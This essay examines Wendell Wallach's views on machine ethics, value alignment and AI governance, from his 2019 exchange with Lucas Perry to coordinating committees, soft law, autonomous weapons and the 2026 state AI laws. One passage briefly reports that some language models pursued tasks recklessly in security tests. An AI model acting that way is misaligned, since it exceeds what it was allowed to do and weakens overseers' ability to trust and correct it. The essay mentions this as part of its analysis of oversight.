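In 2019 Lucas Perry, host of the Future of Life Institute podcast, put the case for alignment to Wallach. He asked Wallach to imagine a system that wants to help us and is very good at learning preferences. By studying our books and films, watching how we behave and talking with us, it would learn what each person wants and what people in general value, including their moral theories. Perry thought this would amount to complete value alignment, though he granted that the abilities it required were far off.

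Wallach replied that he had "no problem with the description", except that it began with "if we had". To get such a system, he said, developers would have to go through the stages that machine ethicists had described. A machine would have to understand what preferences and norms are and how each applies in different contexts. He thought the AI community was making a "leap of faith" by presuming broad abilities without asking how anyone would develop them. He admitted that machine ethics had also done things in the wrong order.

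The wounded soldier shows why the stages matter. He screams at the medic to stop, but he also wants to live, and an hour later he may be glad that the medic ignored him. If he were calm, understood his condition and refused an amputation, the medic would ordinarily have to accept his refusal, because medics need a patient's consent. A machine that only did what people asked, or only kept them alive, would get one of these cases wrong.

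But Wallach conceded a good deal in this reply. If Perry's picture is wrong only because AI lacks certain abilities, then progress in AI will fix it, and there is no objection in principle to alignment by learning preferences. That is in tension with his chapter with Vallor. He had told Perry a few minutes earlier that the chapter's point was that "analytical approaches alone" will not produce machines we can trust.

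He also did not challenge Perry's first condition, that the system "wanted to help us". Much of the difficulty of alignment lies in building such a system.

### What language models change

Language models have since weakened Wallach's reply to Perry. They have picked up much of the understanding that he expected to come in stages, and can usually explain why a medic should ignore a scream but respect a considered refusal. They learned this without being taken through a childhood or given a separate theory of mind. In 2016 Wallach told Shelton that making explicit moral judgements in many different contexts would require consciousness and other capabilities that researchers did not know how to build. Models now make such judgements, often sensible ones, though nobody has shown that they are conscious.

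Language models have become very general without bodies, so nobody can count on bodies to bring machines' values close to ours. This undercuts Cruz's (2019) argument in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* that worries about value alignment were overstated. He argued that a fully general AI would need a body, and that having one would lead it to share the foundations of human morality, such as coordination and sociality.

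Muehlhauser and Helm's genie is also outdated. It recognises only exact specifications, whereas a language model usually infers roughly what a user means, without anyone having defined "harm" for it. Their worry that a machine might learn the wrong lesson from its examples has held up better.

Wallach's scepticism about the next hundred years is harder to test, and it concerns something more specific than common sense. In the Future of Life Institute interview he described a "silent ethic", drawn partly from fifty years of meditation. He thinks that mental states carry information about our choices, and that our thoughts come to rest when we act well on that information. He doubted that machines would come close to this kind of embodied understanding, and testing a language model's answers can't show whether it has any.

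He also said that it might be the foundation of virtue. If so, the chapter and the forecast together imply that nobody should build a superintelligence for a century, because only a virtuous machine can be assured to be safe and machines will lack the foundation of virtue for that long. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to say that "something like virtue" can exist in a machine without this foundation, but then his doubts about embodied understanding would have little to do with safety.

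When he concluded in 2024 that people should review language models' moral decisions, he was judging more ordinary abilities, the kind a high-school student has. How models behave while they work is now a better argument for such review than the quality of their answers, since some have pursued their tasks recklessly in security tests.

Such behaviour supports Wallach's view that a machine can know a lot about ethics and still not be trustworthy. It also fits Muehlhauser and Helm's point about motive, and alignment researchers would call it a failure of alignment. It does not show that virtue would succeed where better training would fail. Human review also has limits, because an agent may take hundreds of steps in an hour and a reviewer has to know which ones to check.

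### Whose "moral intelligence"?

In his write-up of the 2026 interview, Kirkegaard explains the "moral intelligence" that Wallach finds lacking as the responsibility of the people who design, govern and oversee AI. He says Wallach is not suggesting that AI needs an ethical compass of its own. But it would be surprising if Wallach thought AI needed none, since he co-wrote *Moral Machines* and later an argument that advanced AI must have something like virtue.

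Kirkegaard has some support from Wallach himself, who told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that a human with "basic moral intelligence" should review a language model's decisions. But this was a passing remark, and it doesn't imply that only people can have such intelligence. It is unclear what he meant by the phrase in 2026. Based on his earlier work, he has reason to want moral intelligence in both the machines and the people who build them.

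## Why does he rely on governance, and could it reach the most advanced AI?

Wallach has never expected engineers to make AI safe by themselves. In 2024 he told the Carnegie Council that the computer scientists at his workshops had focused on what they could solve with technology, while the machine ethicists thought that "a lot of this has to be managed socially". For him, managing AI socially mostly means governance, a word he uses broadly to cover government and everything else that steers a technology, such as engineering standards, insurance terms and professional codes.

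### Why the law comes late

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to develop faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it. Wallach has worked on it for years with the legal scholar Gary Marchant. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018), they argued that the gap was widening because AI was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down. AI also affects privacy, policing, war, employment and much else, so no single agency can oversee it. Some of its risks fell to no agency at all, and in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* Marchant included existential risk from superintelligence among them. Wallach told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that legislators face another obstacle, because whenever they try to rein in a technology, people tell them they don't understand it.

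The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book, is that a new technology is easy to regulate at first, but nobody yet knows much about what it will do to society. By the time people find out, it is so entrenched that its course is very hard to change. Wallach's example on the Future of Life Institute podcast was social media, which had become part of everyday life before people realised how it could be used to undermine democracy.

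A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because it would still have to guess which harms to prevent. This is a good reason to want rules that people can try early and drop easily if the guess proves wrong.

### The governance coordinating committee

By Wallach's account, he and Marchant had lamented these problems for years before they asked themselves what they would propose instead. Their answer was a governance coordinating committee for each new technology. It would work like an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together. In *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Marchant and Wallach (2013) wanted the committee "mandated to avoid regulation where possible". They described it more fully in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015), where they suggested AI as one of the first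 fields to try it on, partly because opinions about AI had not yet hardened as they had about genetically modified food.

Put together from the 2015 article and the 2019 podcast, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The committee monitors the field and collects what companies, researchers, governments and campaigners are doing about its risks.
2. It brings these groups together, along with members of the public.
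3. It looks for serious risks that nobody is dealing with.
4. For each of these gaps, it looks for a technical fix that is feasible now.
5. If there is none, it asks whether companies can govern themselves.
6. If they can't, it turns to soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct, insurance terms and similar rules that governments do not enforce directly.
7. If that isn't enough either, it recommends hard law, meaning statutes, regulations and treaties backed by government enforcement.

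Wallach likes soft law because anyone can propose it and people can discard it when the technology changes. He admits that different groups may write competing rules and that there is seldom a way to punish violators. In 2018 he and Marchant tried to solve the enforcement problem by finding other people who could apply pressure.

Suppose hospitals start using a neural network to decide which patients with pneumonia can safely go home. A patient it sends home dies, and nobody can work out why it made that decision because the network is opaque. The committee collects similar cases from other hospitals, so it may see a pattern that no single hospital could. It brings together doctors, patients' groups, the developers, insurers and regulators, and finds that no rule sets how much testing such a system needs. It first asks engineers for a tool that shows which facts about a patient led to the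 decision. If they can't build one that is good enough, it asks the developers to promise not to sell the system until they have tested it on the kinds of patients it will serve.

If some developers refuse, the committee promotes a common standard. Hospitals can then decline to buy a system that doesn't meet it, and insurers can decline to cover the developer. When a family sues, a court can treat the standard as a measure of reasonable care. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that publicly promises to follow a standard and then breaks that promise, which it regards as deceiving consumers. The committee asks for a law only if all this fails, perhaps one that bars opaque systems from deciding who goes home. Wallach and Marchant wanted an international congress to decide which opaque systems could be exempt from transparency requirements, what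 tests the risky ones must pass, and where nobody should ever use them.

The procedure is sensible for the hospital, though patients bear the risk while it is under way. Wallach and Marchant recognised that companies were already selling such systems while others were still drafting the standards. They also left hard law until last for a tactical reason. The committee could warn an industry that the alternative to self-governance was a clumsier law, and legislators would trust a committee that had tried everything else. But the warning only works if companies believe a law is coming, and the proposal starts from the observation that legislatures are slow.

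Wallach and Marchant also did not settle who would pay. Their closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, relied mainly on industry members who paid $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to join.

### The exception for weapons

Wallach has always wanted hard law for autonomous weapons. In his 2016 Carnegie Council interview, he said hard law should be limited, but he supported an international ban on weapons that select and kill their own targets. A person would have to take part when the weapon makes the crucial decision, and approval given hours or weeks earlier would not count. Green's *How to Control AI* summarises a 2018 talk in which Wallach said a ban should make these weapons morally unacceptable as well as illegal. Asked about non-lethal autonomous weapons, he replied that the line between lethal and non-lethal is hard to draw, but that the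 priority was to ban clearly lethal ones.

The exception is consistent with his scheme. Governments are the customers for these weapons, so no insurer or buyer can press for restraint. A country that gives them up alone may also fear an enemy that doesn't. The same could be true of the most advanced AI if governments see it as a source of military power.

### From Prague to the 2023 framework

People often told Wallach that the committee was a great idea and that somebody should set it up. Nobody did, so he tried to start it through the international congress his workshops had recommended. The City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* gives the dates as 16–18 April 2020 and the expected attendance as up to 450. Wallach wanted strong representation from China and from poor countries, which other AI initiatives had tended to leave out. Small groups of experts would work out proposals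 beforehand, and the congress would vote on which to pursue.

After the pandemic began, the organisers moved the congress to May 2021 and eventually replaced it with two online events that spring, according to the World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. ICGAI's *Events* records that speakers at one of them presented a plan for a Global Governance Network for AI, an idea that grew out of the committee.

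By his own account, Wallach had more success at the United Nations. He advised the Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, and he said in 2019 that the panel had drawn on his research when it recommended a "network of networks" much like his committee.

His most developed plan came after ChatGPT. He took part in two expert workshops in June 2023, from which the Carnegie Council and the engineering association IEEE drew *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023). It has five parts:

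- a neutral technical organisation that works out which laws, standards and practices have won the widest acceptance
- a Global AI Observatory that reports on AI systems, as close to real time as possible
- a body with "limited enforcement powers" to promote compliance with global standards, possibly within the UN
- a set of methods for certifying that systems meet standards, which the companies that make them may not apply to themselves
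- free technical tools for auditing AI and keeping it accountable

The observatory would keep four registries, covering harmful incidents, new and expected applications, the testing and deployment history of AI systems, and the origins of data, code and models. It would also publish an annual report with scenarios for the next two or three years.

In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen say that only the enforcement body needs a treaty, so work on the rest could start at once. They also suggest confidential channels for whistleblowers and tracking the computing power that AI systems use. Their reasons for tracking it include energy use and the danger that a few companies will monopolise resources. They don't mention that tracking could also reveal when someone is training an unusually powerful model.

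That spring, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had proposed an agency for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites (Klein and Patrick, 2024). Wallach's observatory, by contrast, would mostly collect and publish information. It could warn governments about a dangerous model but could not send inspectors into the laboratory.

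Some of the pieces now exist in other forms. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists a network of national safety institutes, a binding convention from the Council of Europe, and a UN scientific panel that grew out of a 2024 agreement. The panel probably comes closest to the observatory's annual report.

### What should governments do about AGI?

In 2019 Wallach thought governments had little to do about AGI beyond deciding whether to fund some of the research. They might also watch for thresholds that could lead to AGI, but he told the Future of Life Institute podcast that a robust community outside government was already doing so. He preferred to build general mechanisms for governing AI that could later be used to recommend slowing a dangerous technology if such a threshold came near. He called this "wishful thinking at this point".

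Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, start instead from the assumption that superintelligence will arrive this century and ask what good policy would then look like. They ask what weight, $f_Y(X)$, a person who now gives an aim the weight $X$ should give it in the special circumstances $Y$ that superintelligence would bring. This lets them avoid choosing between political outlooks. For example, people who disagree about how much caution a new technology needs could still agree that they should all want more caution than usual with superintelligence, because the chance of human extinction would not be very small.

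One of these circumstances is a race, in which developers who badly want to be first will spend less on safety research, be less willing to wait for tests, and avoid control methods that use a lot of computing power or make the system less capable. Superintelligence might also make it possible to invent a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity. Preventing this could take extreme forms of surveillance and international agreement. Bostrom and colleagues see a possible advantage in one actor becoming powerful enough to stabilise the world in an emergency, for instance by taking central control of the dangerous technology.

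Wallach would find this hard to accept because he fears concentrated power. In 2024 he hoped open models, which anyone can build on, would "democratize AI", though he knew they might also help bad actors. Such models would be much harder to monitor or recall.

But Wallach's case for building general mechanisms now is close to a recommendation from Bostrom and colleagues that governments solve today's coordination problems partly to get practice for larger ones.

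### Would it work in a hurry, or in a race?

Practice helps only if the institutions can act in time. In 2018 Wallach and Marchant expected to revise their guidelines on opaque algorithms "in a few years". That may be soon enough for hospital software, but the first guidelines for AI agents could be obsolete before anyone revises them. Incident reports in near real time would stay useful longer, because they don't require anyone to predict what AI will do.

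A race between developers is a more serious problem. Companies often have reason to agree on standards, since customers and regulators in many countries will then accept the same product. But in a race, a developer may gain most by skipping a safety test while its rivals take the time to run it. An advisory committee can tell developers they would be better off if they all ran the test, but it can't assure any of them that the others will.

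Soft law also depends mostly on pressure from buyers. The hospital could refuse to buy an untested system, but no customer can refuse a model that a company uses only for its own research. If such a model is helping to build its successor, the danger may arise before buyers have any say. To govern such a model, someone would need a right to information from inside the company, and probably the power to make the company stop.

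Marchant noted that governments are reluctant to regulate when they face intense international competition. By July 2026 the alignment researcher David Dalrymple had gone further, arguing on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) that global coordination on the safe use of AI was no longer plausible. Wallach had said in 2019 that without some coordination on emerging technologies "we're all damned". If both are right, the prospects are very poor, though Dalrymple hopes that well-aligned AI systems could form defensive coalitions. In 2024 Wallach wouldn't yet trust a language model with basic moral decisions, so he could hardly accept such coalitions as a substitute for government.

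### "Teeth" and corporate capture

Wallach has changed his view of companies more than the governance mechanisms he proposes. In 2015 he and Marchant called the private sector a critical participant in their committees and thought modern companies understood the need to engage with the public. In 2018 they worried that the EU's data protection rules might needlessly hold back innovation. Under the 2023 framework, companies would still provide technical help but have "no final role" in setting or enforcing norms. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen write that the speed of AI "cries out for an international hard law regime", and that people are "forced to rely on soft law" until one exists.

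By June 2024 he was complaining to the Carnegie Council that even proposals that sounded good did not necessarily have "teeth". He thought "corporate capture" was under way in the United States. By this he meant that companies confuse legislators and buy them off, because politicians need campaign money, and so gain control over who and what gets regulated. He also warned that President Biden's AI initiatives could vanish under a new president. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

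He was just as doubtful about international rules. He said that the United States and China both claimed to want strong governance, but that he had heard of things they did in private that suggested otherwise. He gave no details, so nobody can check this. He thought they most feared enforceable rules, which would be needed to restrain a race.

The description of his 2025 podcast interview on big tech and Kirkegaard's account of his 2026 interview are consistent with this, but both are too general to show which laws he would now support.

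### The laws and agreements of 2026

The White House chose soft law. According to the news digest Ethics.dev, six major AI companies agreed in autumn 2026 to outside safety assessments, under an accord that created no binding federal standards. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That control is very close to what Wallach meant by capture.

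Three states have passed hard law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

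These laws meet several of Wallach's demands. They provide for incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and in Illinois an outside party will check the company's work. The duties fall on developers rather than their customers, so they can apply before any hospital buys a model. State laws also remain in force when a new president takes office.

The penalties under these laws are small, though. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Companies still write their own safety frameworks. No American state can assure a developer in California that its rivals in China are taking the same precautions, so these laws do little about an international race.

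On autonomous weapons, Wallach's early exception, governments have moved more slowly. When he called for a ban in 2016, diplomats had been discussing the subject at the UN for three years. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of talks, they agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, so the talks may still end in soft law. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and armies can keep developing the weapons in the meantime.
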